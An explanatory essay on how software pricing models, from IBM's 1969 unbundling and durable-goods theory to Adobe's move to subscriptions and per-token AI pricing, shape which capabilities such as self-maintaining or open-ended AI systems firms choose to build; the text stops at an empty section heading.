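# How software business models shape which AI capabilities firms choose to build

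## Ways of charging for software, and three kinds of AI system they affect

A software firm's business model determines who pays the firm, what they pay for, and when. Some firms sell a copy of a program once. Others rent out access by the month, bill for measured use or for results, or give the program away and sell advertising beside it. The business model affects what a firm's engineers work on, because an improvement that brings in money under one model may bring in nothing, or lose money, under another. This matters more with artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems can now work for days towards a loosely stated goal, and they cost their sellers money every time someone uses them.

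### Five ways of charging

A perpetual licence lets a customer pay once to use one version of a program for ever. Microsoft sells *Office Home 2024* this way for $149.99. The licence covers one PC or Mac and includes the 2024 desktop versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. A customer who later wants a newer version has to pay again.

A subscription is a recurring fee for access, and access ends when the customer stops paying. Software subscriptions predate the internet. IBM (1970) offered an inventory-control program for its System/360 computers at $175 a month. Today, firms that sell software to businesses usually charge by the seat, meaning one fee for each employee with an account. A subscription is a flat fee if its price does not vary with use, up to any usage limit.

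Metering means charging by measured use. Sellers of language models usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Developers who use Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a leading model of late 2026, pay $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. Other sellers charge in credits that they define themselves. A firm can also add metered charges to a fixed fee, which economists call a two-part tariff. The office-software company monday.com does something close to this by charging for seats plus AI credits, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).

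An outcome-based price is a charge for each result delivered. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, has introduced a meter that counts some customer requests resolved by an AI agent without human intervention. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Billing for most of Atlassian's new meters takes effect on 3 December 2026, according to *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (Nordqvist, 2026). The definition of "resolved" matters a great deal in such a contract, because an agent may finish answering a customer whose problem remains unsolved. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook*, an investor's guide for founders, distinguishes a charge per completed task from a charge per successful outcome. The buyer pays for the agent's failure under the first charge,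 whereas the seller bears the cost under the second.

With advertising, the user pays nothing and a third party pays for the user's attention. OpenAI announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* that advertisers could pay per click as well as per thousand views. *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click, but advertisers can pay less than their maximum. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reports that one account paid $1.72 per click. Rijo also estimates that a click would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return advertisers get from Google, so this early price from a single account may not last.

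### IBM's unbundling, and what came after it

Until 1969, most programs had no separate price. IBM, the dominant computer maker of the time, included software, training and engineers' help in the price of its machines, and its rivals did the same. The Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* describes the free programs as an incentive to buy IBM hardware and a way to meet customers' needs.

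That arrangement affected how much effort went into the programs. Burton Grad, who managed software development at IBM, told the Computer History Museum (2007) that IBM assembled a team of about fifteen to write a linear programming code, which finds the best use of limited resources, and charged nothing for it. Oil companies, he said, would not have bought System/360 computers without one. Programs that did less for hardware sales could get less care. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Grad recalled that for the smaller machines IBM mainly wanted a catalogue showing a wide variety of uses, and hardly worried whether a particular program worked.

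Grad's superior Archie McGill proposed that IBM sell software in about 1967 and again in 1968. Management turned the idea down both times because charging for programs that had been free might lose customers, and nobody could yet name a firm making real money from software products. In 1968 Control Data, a rival computer maker, sued IBM for monopoly practices, and advisers told IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr, that selling everything as one package exposed the company to more such suits. In December 1968 he set up a task force of over a hundred people to price the parts separately, which IBM called unbundling. Williams, who served on it with Grad, said the main purpose was to avoid a suit by the Justice Department and that IBM would have waited another five years if it could. The department sued anyway in January 1969, while the task force was still at work.

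On 23 June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge for 17 programs from 1 January 1970, and it cut its hardware prices by three per cent. It kept its operating systems free, reasoning that a computer could not run without one, and did not charge for all of them until the late 1970s. IBM's sales forecasts were poor. Its marketing staff would support an estimate of only about 40 sales for CICS, a program that handles transactions from many terminals at once, but by Grad's count it sold some 15,000 copies.

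Once programs had to make a profit, IBM changed what it chose to develop. Its Data Processing Division began with four to five hundred developers for priced software and found that large customers would not buy ready-made applications such as insurance systems. By about 1974, roughly a hundred developers remained. Hardware sales still influenced the design of their products. Other divisions had to approve each new product, and they cared how many computers it would sell, so they insisted that it run only on the newest machines and system software. Each product therefore started with no installed base of customers. Grad's account may be one-sided, since he was speaking nearly forty years later about colleagues who had stood in the way of his products. But it is entirely plausible that the way IBM earned its money led to a technical decision to drop support for older machines.

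Monthly charges and one-time licences coexisted from then on. The personal computers of the 1980s made the perpetual licence familiar, often sold as disks in a box. From around 2000, more and more firms ran software on their own servers and sold subscriptions to use it through a web browser. In the 2020s, sellers of language models began to charge by the token. The older ways of charging have survived alongside the newer ones, sometimes within a single product. Frontier reports that Salesforce, whose software manages customer relationships, sells its Agentforce agents by the credit, the conversation, the user and the resolution. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* places the company in a wider shift from subscription fees towards charges for use and results.

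### Self-maintaining, user-trained and open-ended systems

Three kinds of system put these ways of charging under strain, because each changes something that sellers charge for or pay for.

A self-maintaining system is software that repairs, updates or improves itself without the seller or the customer doing the work. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running other programs across many servers, does this in a limited way by restarting programs that crash and moving work off servers that fail. A company goes further if it lets a coding agent monitor its billing program's error reports and write, test and deploy fixes. Scheduled patches from a seller are not self-maintenance, even when they install automatically, because the seller's engineers wrote them. The customer may not notice the difference, but the seller does, because it pays the engineers and may charge the customer for their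 work.

In a user-trained system, a single customer's data or feedback lastingly changes how the system behaves. This can happen through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on that customer's examples, or through stored memory. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, keeps details from one conversation and uses them in later ones. A lawyer who pastes a contract into a chat also gets answers fitted to that contract, but this is not user training if the system stores nothing and the effect ends with the conversation. Lasting changes matter commercially because a customer who switches suppliers may lose them.

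An open-ended system takes a broad goal from the customer and decides what steps to take and how long to work, so its choices largely determine how much computing the job uses. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 this way, reporting that in the company's own tests the model worked on ambiguous engineering tasks for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, each handling part of the job. A payroll program that runs through a fixed list of steps for ten hours is not open-ended, because its programmers chose the steps.

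One product can belong to all three kinds, such as an agent that remembers a customer's preferences, repairs its own tools and works unsupervised for a week.

### What each use costs the seller

IBM's task force had to price software with the company's hardware formulas, even though, as Grad told the Computer History Museum, each additional copy of a finished program cost essentially nothing to make. The same is still true of Microsoft Office. Microsoft also spends almost nothing each time a buyer opens Word, and the buyer pays for the electricity.

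Running a language model costs money because specialised chips must do a lot of arithmetic with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to produce each token. The thousandth question therefore costs about as much to answer as the first, if the two are of similar length. This is why Bessemer Venture Partners advise founders to consider the cost of running models when they set prices, which makers of word processors had little reason to do.

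Published token prices are only a rough guide to that cost, because a seller may charge well above it or, to win customers, below it. The ratios between prices are more informative. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal $8, for text that the model has already processed and whose intermediate results are cached. This discount makes a large difference for agents, which typically reread the record of their work at every step. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and the record averages 100,000 tokens. The model then reads 10 million tokens, which would cost $80 at the full price and $2 from the cache, excluding the charge for processing the text the first time. If the agent also writes 1,000 tokens at each step, that adds $4, so the same job could cost $84 or $6, depending on engineering that the customer never sees.

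Most of the strongest models also run only on machines that the seller or its cloud partners control. The main exceptions are open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run at their own expense. Hosting gives a seller powers that Microsoft lacks over a copy of Office on someone's own computer, including the power to withdraw a model permanently. Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and it diverts many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. It has also apologized for a period when customers could not reach Claude Fable 5 at all.

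In the 1960s, the firm C-E-I-R made its money by renting out time on its computers. It had a better linear programming code than others, and according to Grad, it could charge oil companies a premium for machine time because they had to come to C-E-I-R to use the code.

### The profit test and the social test

Whether a firm gains by building a capability comes down to three amounts. Let R be the revenue the capability adds, C the running cost it adds and D the cost of developing it. The firm builds when

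R − C > D.

R covers everything the firm sells, so it can be negative. IBM's managers made this calculation in 1967 when they weighed income from software against computer sales they might lose. For a long-lived product, R and C are totals over the years, with later money counting for less. The firm has to forecast them, and the history of CICS suggests that such forecasts can be far off.

Society's sum uses different amounts. Let V be the value the capability adds for users, before they pay for it, and H the harm it does to people outside the sale, which economists call an externality. Society gains when

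V − C − H > D.

Revenue does not appear here because a payment from user to seller only transfers money. If users would pay up to $10 million for a capability and the seller collects $4 million, the other $6 million is still a benefit to users, but it gives the seller no incentive to build the capability.

Running cost and development cost are the same in both tests, so a firm's interest and society's can differ only where R differs from V − H. If R is smaller, firms may not build worthwhile capabilities. If R is larger, they may build things that do more harm than good, or that only take customers from a rival whose product was just as useful. How a firm charges matters because it changes R, while V may stay the same.

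Suppose an improvement lets a model write the same report with half the tokens. A report now takes a million written tokens, for which customers pay $40 at Anthropic's price and the seller pays $20 in computing (an invented figure). Customers order a million reports a year. The improvement costs $4 million to develop and would save $10 million of computing in the first year, and users would get the same reports, so society gains. A seller that charges a flat fee, or $40 per finished report, keeps its revenue and the saving. A seller that charges by the token saves the same $10 million but loses $20 million in revenue. It could try to raise its price per token, since each token now does more, but competitors limit how much it can charge. At the old price, it would have to sell more than 2.4 million reports that year, instead of one million, for the improvement to increase its profit.

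## Selling versions: why upgrade revenue discourages software that lasts

Microsoft earns nothing more from a buyer of *Office Home 2024* until the buyer decides a newer version is worth paying for, so a copy that still works well in 2030 competes with whatever Microsoft sells by then. Economists call such a product a durable good because it stays useful for years. The theory of durable goods goes back to Coase's *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), and it explains fairly precisely when a firm that depends on one-time sales would prefer that its product not last.

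### A price cut that buyers foresee

Coase argued that a monopolist, a firm without rivals, competes with its own later sales when it sells a durable good. Once the customers willing to pay most have bought, the firm wants to lower its price to sell to everyone else, and customers who expect this will wait. If the firm can change its price very often, buyers lose almost nothing by waiting, and the price falls close to the cost of production straight away.

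Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, gave a two-period version of the argument, which the lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* derive step by step. Suppose that a program stays useful for two years, that it costs nothing to make or copy, and that money next year is worth as much as money today. In each year, the price P at which Q customers want to use the program is

P = 100 − Q.

The most eager customer would therefore pay almost $100 for a year's use, the fiftieth $50, and the hundredth nothing. A firm that rents out the program earns the most by charging $50 a year. Fifty customers pay each year, so the firm earns $5,000 over two years.

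Now suppose the firm sells copies that last both years. It could match the $5,000 by selling 50 copies at $100 each and then never selling another. But in the second year, 50 people still have no copy, and the firm can earn $625 by selling to half of them at $25. Customers can foresee this, so the fiftieth customer, who could wait and pay $25, will pay only $75 in the first year, and the firm ends up with $4,375.

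It can do slightly better by selling fewer copies at first. If it sells Q₁ copies in the first year, its best price in the second is half of 100 − Q₁. The last customer to buy in the first year pays for one year's use plus the price of buying later, which comes to 1.5 × (100 − Q₁). The firm's revenue over both years is

1.5 × Q₁ × (100 − Q₁) + (100 − Q₁)²/4,

and this is largest when Q₁ is 40. The firm sells 40 copies at $90 and then 30 at $30, for a total of $4,500. It loses $500 compared with renting because it has a commitment problem: it cannot bind itself today to what it will not want to do later, which here means keeping its price up.

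A program that stopped working after a year would solve the problem. The firm would sell 50 copies at $50, then another 50 at the same price a year later, just as if it had rented them out.

| | First year | Second year | Seller earns | Users gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version lasts one year (or firm rents it out) | 50 at $50 | 50 at $50 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Version lasts two years | 40 at $90 | 30 at $30 | $4,500 | $3,250 | $7,750 |

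Customers pay less for a program that wears out, but Bulow argued in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986) that a firm can still gain by shortening its product's life if it cannot keep its promises about the future. Such a firm uses a short-lived product as a substitute for the promise. Bulow was replying to the economist Peter Swan, who concluded in 1972 that even a monopolist would make its product last as long as was efficient. Swan's reasoning was similar to the argument that a firm gains nothing from a shorter product life because customers pay less. Bulow accepted his conclusion only for firms that can keep their promises.

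Bulow gives an example with the same demand, in which a unit costs $20 to make in the first year and $10 in the second. A firm that rents earns $4,050. A firm that sells earns the most, $3,725, by making half its first-year units fail after a year, even though durable ones would cost no more to make. It would earn $3,645 if they all survived and $3,625 if they all failed.

Rivals weaken this incentive. In another of Bulow's examples, where short-lived and long-lived units cost the same per year of use, a monopolist makes nothing that survives into the second period. When two firms compete, 60 per cent of their units survive, and the share approaches 100 per cent as more firms enter, because a unit that lasts takes a future sale from a competitor as well as from its maker. The number of buyers also matters. In the lecture notes' example of a market with only two customers, the seller can hold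 its price until the keener one has bought. That customer gains nothing by waiting, so selling brings in more than renting. A firm with a few very large clients may therefore avoid Coase's problem altogether.

### Upkeep, and who can withhold it

Programs become less useful as operating systems, tax rules and methods of attack change. In the example, the one-year version resembles a program that nobody updates, and the two-year version resembles one that maintains itself. Self-maintenance here reduces revenue by $500 (R = −$500), so by the profit test the firm would reject it even if it cost nothing to develop. The value V to users, before subtracting what they pay, rises by $250, because 20 more people use the program in the second year and only ten fewer use it in the first. Society would gain from any self-maintaining version that cost less than $250 to develop.

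The calculation changes if the firm has to pay someone to write the replacement version. If self-maintenance makes that work unnecessary, the firm gains by building it when the replacement would have cost over $500 more than self-maintenance. Coding agents affect both costs. If they mainly reduce the cost of writing new versions, they weaken this reason for building software that doesn't need replacing.

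A firm can also end a version's useful life by withdrawing support after the sale. On 11 July 2006, shortly before the planned launch of Windows Vista, Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 98 and Windows Me. In December 2005, 22 per cent of PC users were still running the old systems, according to a press report cited in *Destructive Creation* (Calvano, 2006). Patching eight-year-old software costs money, so the decision does not prove that Microsoft wanted to push people towards Vista, but it had that effect, and only because those computers could not patch themselves.

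In Calvano's model, a monopolist can wreck every copy it has sold and release a new version at the same time. This power raises its profit because it brings the firm closer to the position of one that rents out its product. Calvano also points to makers of copiers and computers, including Kodak and Xerox, which critics accused of refusing to deal with independent repair firms. Independent repairers keep old machines running without the maker's help, and an AI agent that patched an abandoned program would do much the same.

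Updates over the internet let the seller shorten a product's life more directly. Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev (2025), in *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence*, model a firm that chooses how long its product will last, sells it, and can then try to shorten its life with a software update. The attempt may fail, for instance because a public outcry forces the firm to reverse the update. They prove that the firm will try whenever small reductions cost it almost nothing, and that it earns less overall than if it could commit in advance not to try.

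In one of their examples, customers value a period's use at 5 or 7, and the product costs 3 to make. The firm builds it so that 75 per cent of units survive into the second period. If the firm can later issue an update with an even chance of working, it tries to cut that share to 50 per cent, because customers whose units fail will buy again. Customers expect this, so they pay 8.125 at the start instead of 8.75. Working through the example gives the firm a total profit of 9.25, compared with 10.25 if it could commit to leaving the product alone.

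This seems to contradict Calvano, who finds that destroying old copies is profitable. But Calvano's firm suffers from Coase's problem, and destroying old copies protects it from its own later price cuts. In the example from Arbuzov and colleagues, the firm sells to every customer at the start, so it has no later price cut to prevent and the shorter life is wasteful.

Arbuzov and colleagues' main real case is Apple, which paid a €25 million fine in France for slowing down older iPhones without telling their owners and agreed to pay $500 million to settle a class action in the United States. Apple's motive is disputed. Arbuzov and colleagues cite researchers who think some updates slow phones down to spare ageing batteries. They also cite an earlier model by Ramesh Shankar in which a partial slowdown is never the most profitable choice. Their own result shows that a profit motive could lead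 a firm to do what Apple did, but not that profit was Apple's motive.

### Upgrades that cost more than they are worth

A firm that depends on upgrade revenue may also release too many upgrades. *The neo-Luddite's lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) explains how this can happen even when all customers are alike, the new version is better, and the firm loses money by releasing it.

The model is based on how word processors handle files. A new version can open documents from the old one, but not the reverse. Customers benefit from exchanging files and lose time learning a new version. Some customers buy in the first period, and others arrive in the second, when the firm can release an upgrade. For simplicity, developing the upgrade is assumed to cost nothing.

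Suppose that 80 per cent of users bought the old version and 20 per cent arrive later. Each old user who upgrades loses 10 by having to relearn the software. Being able to exchange files with everyone is worth 12 to each user, and proportionately less if only some files will open. The new version is worth 5 more to each user than the old one. If all the old users upgrade, the loss from relearning is 0.8 × 10 = 8 per person, averaged over all users. The gain is 5 per person, because newcomers also benefit from the better version. Their own learning doesn't count as a loss, because they would have had to learn one version or the other. Society therefore loses 3 per person, so the firm should not release the upgrade.

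The firm always releases the new version in the second period. By then it already has the old users' money, and newcomers will pay 5 more for the new version, which costs nothing to supply. Whether the old users then upgrade depends on what they expect each other to do.

If each old user expects the others to upgrade, anyone who stays behind will be unable to open anybody's files. Upgrading then brings 5 in quality and 12 in file exchange, minus 10 for relearning, so an old user will pay up to 7 for an upgrade that leaves old users as a group worse off. If each old user expects the others to stay put, upgrading brings the same 5 in quality but only 2.4 in file exchange, from being able to open newcomers' documents. After subtracting 10 for relearning, the result is −2.6, so no old user would upgrade even for free. Old users then keep the old version while newcomers use the new one. Old users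 lose 1.92 in total because they cannot open newcomers' files, and newcomers gain 1, so society is still worse off by 0.92.

Ellison and Fudenberg do not claim to know which expectation is more realistic. In both cases, the firm loses as much as society does. When everyone upgrades, the firm collects 5.6 from old users and an extra 1 from newcomers, a second-period gain of 6.6. But first-period customers who expect this will each pay 12 less for the original program, which costs the firm 9.6. The firm would be 3 better off if it could promise at the start never to release the upgrade. Promising free upgrades would not help, because customers would still have to relearn the program.

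Spreadsheet users in the 1980s had a cruder version of the problem. In September 1985 Lotus released version 2 of its spreadsheet 1-2-3, which could use more memory and a maths coprocessor but had a new file format. It could read only some of the old worksheets and could not save in the old format. Many firms held off upgrading. Lotus's later releases could read and write the older formats, and other makers of spreadsheets, word processors and databases did much the same. Excel, Word and WordPerfect each changed their file formats at least three times in a decade but could still open old files.

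Complaints then shifted to upgrades that people felt they had to buy. A New Zealand newspaper reported in November 1997 that many organisations doubted the advantages of Office 97 but seemed resigned to having "no choice but to use" it. Customers in the model behave this way when each expects the others to upgrade. The evidence is anecdotal, though, and the press reports on Lotus conflict. In May 1986 *PC Week* reported that fear of incompatibility was increasing sales of release 2, whereas other papers had said that fear was holding sales back.

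Ellison and Fudenberg's other argument does not depend on the firm breaking a promise. It assumes that the customers who value a program most also care most about exchanging files. When someone upgrades, every remaining user of the old version loses a little. The firm takes this loss into account only through the price of the old version, which must be low enough for its least keen buyer, the person who minds the loss least.

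For example, if customers are spread evenly on a scale of keenness from 0 to 1 and the upper half buys the program, the least keen buyer is at ½ and the average buyer is at ¾. So if only a few people upgrade, the firm takes account of only two-thirds of the harm that each upgrade does to other users, and it may sell too many. If everyone values file exchange equally, the firm takes full account of the harm. Even then, a ban on upgrades can sometimes help customers, because offering the upgrade leads the firm to sell fewer copies of the basic version. But Ellison and Fudenberg warn against reading their results as "a call for immediate government intervention", and their model leaves out competitors.

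### When old copies push a firm to improve

Selling upgrades need not be wasteful. Software firms can usually tell who owns an earlier version and charge them less. In October 2007, a new copy of Windows Vista Home cost about $215 and an upgrade about $95. Fudenberg and Tirole (1997), in *Upgrades, Trade-Ins and BuyBacks*, find that such discounts are the most profitable choice when the improvement is small, and that every owner of the old version then upgrades if both versions cost almost nothing to produce. For a large improvement, the firm would rather charge existing owners more than new customers, since the keenest customers tend to buy first, but it cannot because owners can pose as new customers. The model does not include relearning or file formats. Existing owners pay only for the improvement, so the firm has to improve the software to earn more from them.

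Even a monopolist may earn little from upgrades. *Quality, Upgrades, and (the Loss of) Market Power in a Dynamic Monopoly* (Anton and Biglaiser, 2008) studies a firm that sells to many identical customers and can add a new feature every period, forever. Suppose a feature is worth $10 a year forever to customers who value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The feature is worth $100 to them today, but in some outcomes the firm can charge only $10 for it.

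Customers hold the price down by their willingness to wait. If they all refuse this year's feature, the firm will bundle it with next year's feature at a price that leaves them some of the gain. Anyone who bought early would still want the bundle in order to keep up, and would then pay for the first feature twice, so buying early is worth only one year's use. If quality stops growing, if there is a final period, or if there are only a few buyers, the firm captures all of the gain.

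The model allows any outcome between $10 and $100 and does not predict which will occur. Microsoft, which had been fighting competition cases in America and Europe, helped fund the work, but the proof's validity does not depend on who funded it. If upgrades bring in little revenue, a firm has less to lose by selling software that maintains itself.

Evidence from computer chips suggests that durability can even speed up innovation. Processors hardly wear out, and 82 per cent of PC purchases in 2004 replaced an older machine, so a chipmaker has to offer something better to sell to most of its customers. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, modelled the rivalry between Intel and AMD, which together made 95 per cent of PC processors. They fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004 and then simulated the market without AMD.

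With both Intel and AMD in the market, the best available chip improved by 20 per cent about 0.599 times a quarter. With Intel alone, the rate was 4.2 per cent higher, at 0.624. A monopolist competes mainly with the chips its customers already own, and it can charge enough for a better one to make the research worthwhile. Customers were still about $12 billion a year better off with AMD in the market, because prices were lower. Both rates were well below the 0.869 that would have been best for firms and customers together.

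AMD never left the market, so the estimate depends on the model's description of how customers and firms behave. It also depends on how much the monopolist needs its old customers. A monopolist with a steady flow of new buyers innovates less than two rivals would. When Goettler and Gordon assume that chips wear out faster, innovation falls and profits rise, whether there is one firm or two. This result fits Bulow's view that firms gain when their products wear out. It also means that customers who own lasting products can force a firm to make real improvements, even though the firm would prefer that its products did not last.

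### From sold copies to AI systems

In these models, a firm that sells copies and cannot commit to its future actions may lose money when those copies last. None of the models includes software that repairs or improves itself, so it is an inference that such a firm would leave those capabilities out of an AI product. The inference is stronger for repair than for improvement.

Self-repair mainly lengthens a version's life, as in the two-period example. Self-improvement also gives customers the next version for free. If customers were all alike and trusted the firm, it could include the value of those future improvements in the original price and lose nothing. But Bulow assumes that buyers know before they pay how long a product will last, and a buyer can hardly test whether a program will still be fixing its own faults in five years. Customers who doubt that it will won't pay much for the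 capability, so the firm has little reason to build it, whatever happens to its later prices.

AI could also reduce the waste that Ellison and Fudenberg describe. Under their condition and with the numbers above, releasing the new version becomes worthwhile for society once the cost of relearning for each old user falls from 10 to below 6.25. An agent that moved a user's settings across and explained the changes might reduce the cost that far. An agent that converted new files for the old program would do more, since old users could keep their version and lose nothing.

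Over both periods, such a converter would also benefit the firm, leaving it 1 better off than with no release instead of 3 worse off. But once the firm has sold the first copies, it collects 6.6 from the upgrade if files are incompatible but only 1 if they are compatible. It would have good reason to want the converter at the start and to drop it later, so a working converter seems more likely to come from somebody else.

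The argument is less worrying for a program with strong competitors, because rival firms can win customers by offering software that lasts. It hardly applies to the leading AI models that firms host and charge for by the token, because a customer of a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 owns no copy that could compete with its successor. The incentive against making software last applies mainly to programs that firms sell outright, such as *Office Home 2024*, and to whatever AI they build into them.

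## Subscriptions and maintenance contracts: being paid for upkeep

A firm that rents out its program doesn't have to compete with copies it sold earlier, which is why renting earned $500 more than selling lasting copies in the two-year example above. Subscribers gain nothing by waiting for a lower price, since each payment covers only the current year. When the firm releases something new, they can't decline it and keep using an old copy for free.

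Renting out software instead of selling copies changes what upkeep is worth to a firm. Suppose it would cost $600 in engineers' time to write the version customers use in the second year, but the firm could instead spend $400 to make the first version maintain itself. A firm that rents out its software collects the same revenue either way, so it builds the self-maintaining version and saves $200. A firm that sells copies would also save $200, but it would lose $500 in revenue because its copies would last longer, so it pays the engineers to write the new version.

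Customers get none of the $200 that the renting firm saves, since they pay the same rent for the same use.

All this depends on whether the firm can cut off a customer who stops paying, which is simple when the program runs on the seller's servers. Adobe makes design software such as Photoshop, and many of its programs still run on customers' own computers. In McKinsey's *Reborn in the cloud*, an interview with two Adobe executives, finance chief Mark Garrett says the company had to build systems to manage downloads and track what each user was entitled to.

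### Releasing features when they are finished

Subscriptions also change how soon customers get new features. A firm that sells licences usually holds finished features for the next version, while a firm that runs the software for its subscribers can release each one when it is ready. Choudhary (2007), in *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service*, modelled this difference for a publisher without rivals. In the model, the publisher "under most conditions" invests more in development if it sells subscriptions. The software is then better, the publisher makes more profit and society is better off.

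A simplified example, with numbers that are not Choudhary's, shows why timing matters. A firm works in 18-month cycles and always has the same potential customers. In one cycle it develops an amount q of new features, finishing them at a steady pace. This costs cq² per potential customer, where c is a constant, so each extra feature costs more than the last. The features stay useful for three more cycles. The amounts that potential customers would pay to use one unit of features for one cycle are spread evenly between $0 and $1. The firm's best price is 50 cents, which half of them pay, so a unit of features earns 25 cents per potential customer per cycle.

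Licence buyers receive all the features at the end of the cycle, in the next version, and use them for three cycles. The firm's profit is

3 × q/4 − cq²,

which is largest when q is 0.375/c. Subscribers also get to use the features while the firm is still working on the rest. They have the first one for almost the whole cycle and the last for almost none of it, which averages out at half a cycle more. The firm's profit is then

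3.5 × q/4 − cq²,

and its best choice of q is 0.4375/c. It develops a sixth more than the licence seller and earns 36 per cent more profit.

The example assumes the licence seller can keep its price up. If it loses a tenth of its revenue because customers wait for price cuts, as in the two-year example, it develops only 0.3375/c, and the subscription seller's lead grows to about 30 per cent.

The subscription seller's lead in development can also disappear. If the licence seller released a version every three months, its customers would wait six weeks on average for new features, which is very little when those features last four and a half years. The subscription seller also develops less than the licence seller if running the features costs it over about 7 cents more per unit, user and cycle than customers would spend running them on their own machines. The extra cost is probably far below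 that for a word processor, but it may not be for features that call a large language model every time someone uses them.

The example also assumes that the firm collects the full market value of its improvements. A subscription seller does so only if better software lets it raise the price, attract new customers or keep people who would otherwise have left. If the price doesn't change and many subscribers would have stayed anyway, it may collect much less. In the example, the subscription seller loses its lead once it misses out on a seventh of the value while the licence seller collects all of it. But the licence seller may not collect all of it either, since Anton and Biglaiser's model, described earlier, allows outcomes in which a seller of upgrades collects only a tenth.

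Models with more than one way of buying give more mixed results. *Analyzing Software as a Service with Per-Transaction Charges* models competition between a provider that hosts software and charges per transaction and a rival selling packages that customers install and maintain themselves. Depending on conditions, both can survive or one fails. In *Revenue Maximization for Consumer Software* (2020), a single publisher can offer licences, subscriptions or both. Because users differ in how long they want the program, offering both is likely to earn the most for most products, though licences alone do better in some settings. But in that model users find the program steadily less appealing over time, whereas the case for subscriptions in Choudhary's model depends on the publisher improving the software.

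### Adobe's switch

Adobe went further than offering both and switched to subscriptions. Its main product had been Creative Suite, a package of up to 16 programs that brought in about $2 billion a year. Fortune (2012) gave prices of up to $2,600 for a licence and $1,400 for an upgrade, with a new version usually every 18 months.

Customers who owned old copies of its software were holding Adobe back. For a long time the company sold about three million units a year, so it increased revenue by raising prices or steering people towards more expensive packages. Customers were very satisfied, but Dan Cohen, Adobe's vice president for strategy, told McKinsey that when the company looked more closely, they were saying things like "I'm happy with what I have" and saw no need to buy again. In the recession of 2008 and 2009, revenue fell by about 20 per cent. Adobe's situation was close to what the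 theory of durable goods predicts for a firm whose products last.

The difficulty of persuading users to upgrade also affected Adobe's product decisions, according to The Next Web (2013), which cited its own sources. Moorman, Avdiushko and Vincent (2018), who interviewed the company's marketing chief, report in *Adobe* that engineers developed new features all the time but had to wait for the next launch in the 18-month cycle to release them.

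Adobe launched a subscription called Creative Cloud in May 2012, alongside version 6 of Creative Suite. A year later it announced that new features would go only to subscribers. Garrett told McKinsey that selling both products would have cost twice as much. By then developers were finishing new features for the subscription every month or quarter, and Adobe saw no sense in holding them back for a boxed product released a year later.

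So features did reach customers sooner, as in Choudhary's model. Whether Adobe also invested more is harder to tell. Adobe's *Form 10-K* for 2014, its annual report to American regulators, gives these figures for the whole company:

| Financial year | Revenue | Share from subscriptions | Research and development | Share of revenue | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $4,404m | 15% | $743m | 17% | $833m |
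| 2013 | $4,055m | 28% | $827m | 20% | $290m |
| 2014 | $4,147m | 50% | $844m | 20% | $268m |

Adobe's research spending rose by 11 per cent in 2013, but the company attributes this mainly to bonuses and stock awards. The awards cost more because Adobe's share price had risen and staff could claim the shares sooner, so the increase does not clearly reflect more research. Nearly half of the increase in research spending as a share of revenue came from the fall in revenue. The figures also include Adobe's marketing software, a separate and fast-growing business.

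Adobe's longer record is no clearer. In the quarter to 29 May 2026, when subscriptions made up 97 per cent of revenue, Adobe spent $1,198 million on research, about 18 per cent of revenue and almost the same share as in 2012. It now spends more on research every quarter than it did in the whole of 2012, which fits Choudhary's prediction about the amount of investment. But Adobe's revenue has grown about sixfold, so it would probably be spending far more on research however it charged.

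There is better evidence that the switch changed what Adobe's engineers worked on. The annual report describes a plan to move existing customers to subscriptions, partly by having engineers focus on cloud features that desktop versions could not offer. One of these was Creative Cloud Libraries, which let people use their design materials on several devices. Adobe also built mobile apps and bought Behance, a social network where designers show their work. Features like these give people a reason to keep subscribing, and they depend on servers that Adobe controls.

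Whether Adobe's subscription saved customers money depended on how often they had upgraded before. Ortutay (2013) reported in *Adobe shifts to subscriptions for software package* that it started at $50 a month for an individual. Someone who bought every upgrade to the most expensive package had been paying the equivalent of $78 a month. But someone who paid $2,600 for that package and kept it would have spent less than a subscriber after four years and four months. Adobe's annual report presents the low monthly price as attractive to people who had been unwilling to pay for upgrades, and paid subscriptions rose from 1.4 million to 3.5 million during 2014.

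Many customers disliked the change. eWeek's *Adobe Creative Cloud Move Elevates Company, Stymies Users* reported their concern when Adobe announced it, and photographers objected so strongly that Adobe created a cheaper plan with only its photo-editing programs, Photoshop and Lightroom. The price of the full package has since risen. PetaPixel's *If You Have Adobe Creative Cloud, Your Price Could Increase Next Month* (2025) gives the monthly price as $59.99 until June 2025, when Adobe replaced the plan in North America with one that includes more generative AI. Adobe's *Creative Cloud Pro brings new tools and creative controls* (2025) lists the new price as $69.99, 40 per cent above the original $50 without adjusting for inflation. Adobe moved existing members to the new plan automatically and charged them the higher price from their next renewal. New customers could choose a Standard plan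 at $54.99.

Microsoft introduced Office 365, a subscription with free updates, in 2011 but kept selling separate versions of Office. Customers can still buy a copy to keep, such as *Office Home 2024*, an option Adobe withdrew, so Microsoft's subscription has to be worth more to them than that copy. Selling both matches the advice in *Revenue Maximization for Consumer Software*. It also shows that a firm can move to subscriptions without ending licence sales, at least if it can afford to support both.

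### Customers who pay whether or not the software improves

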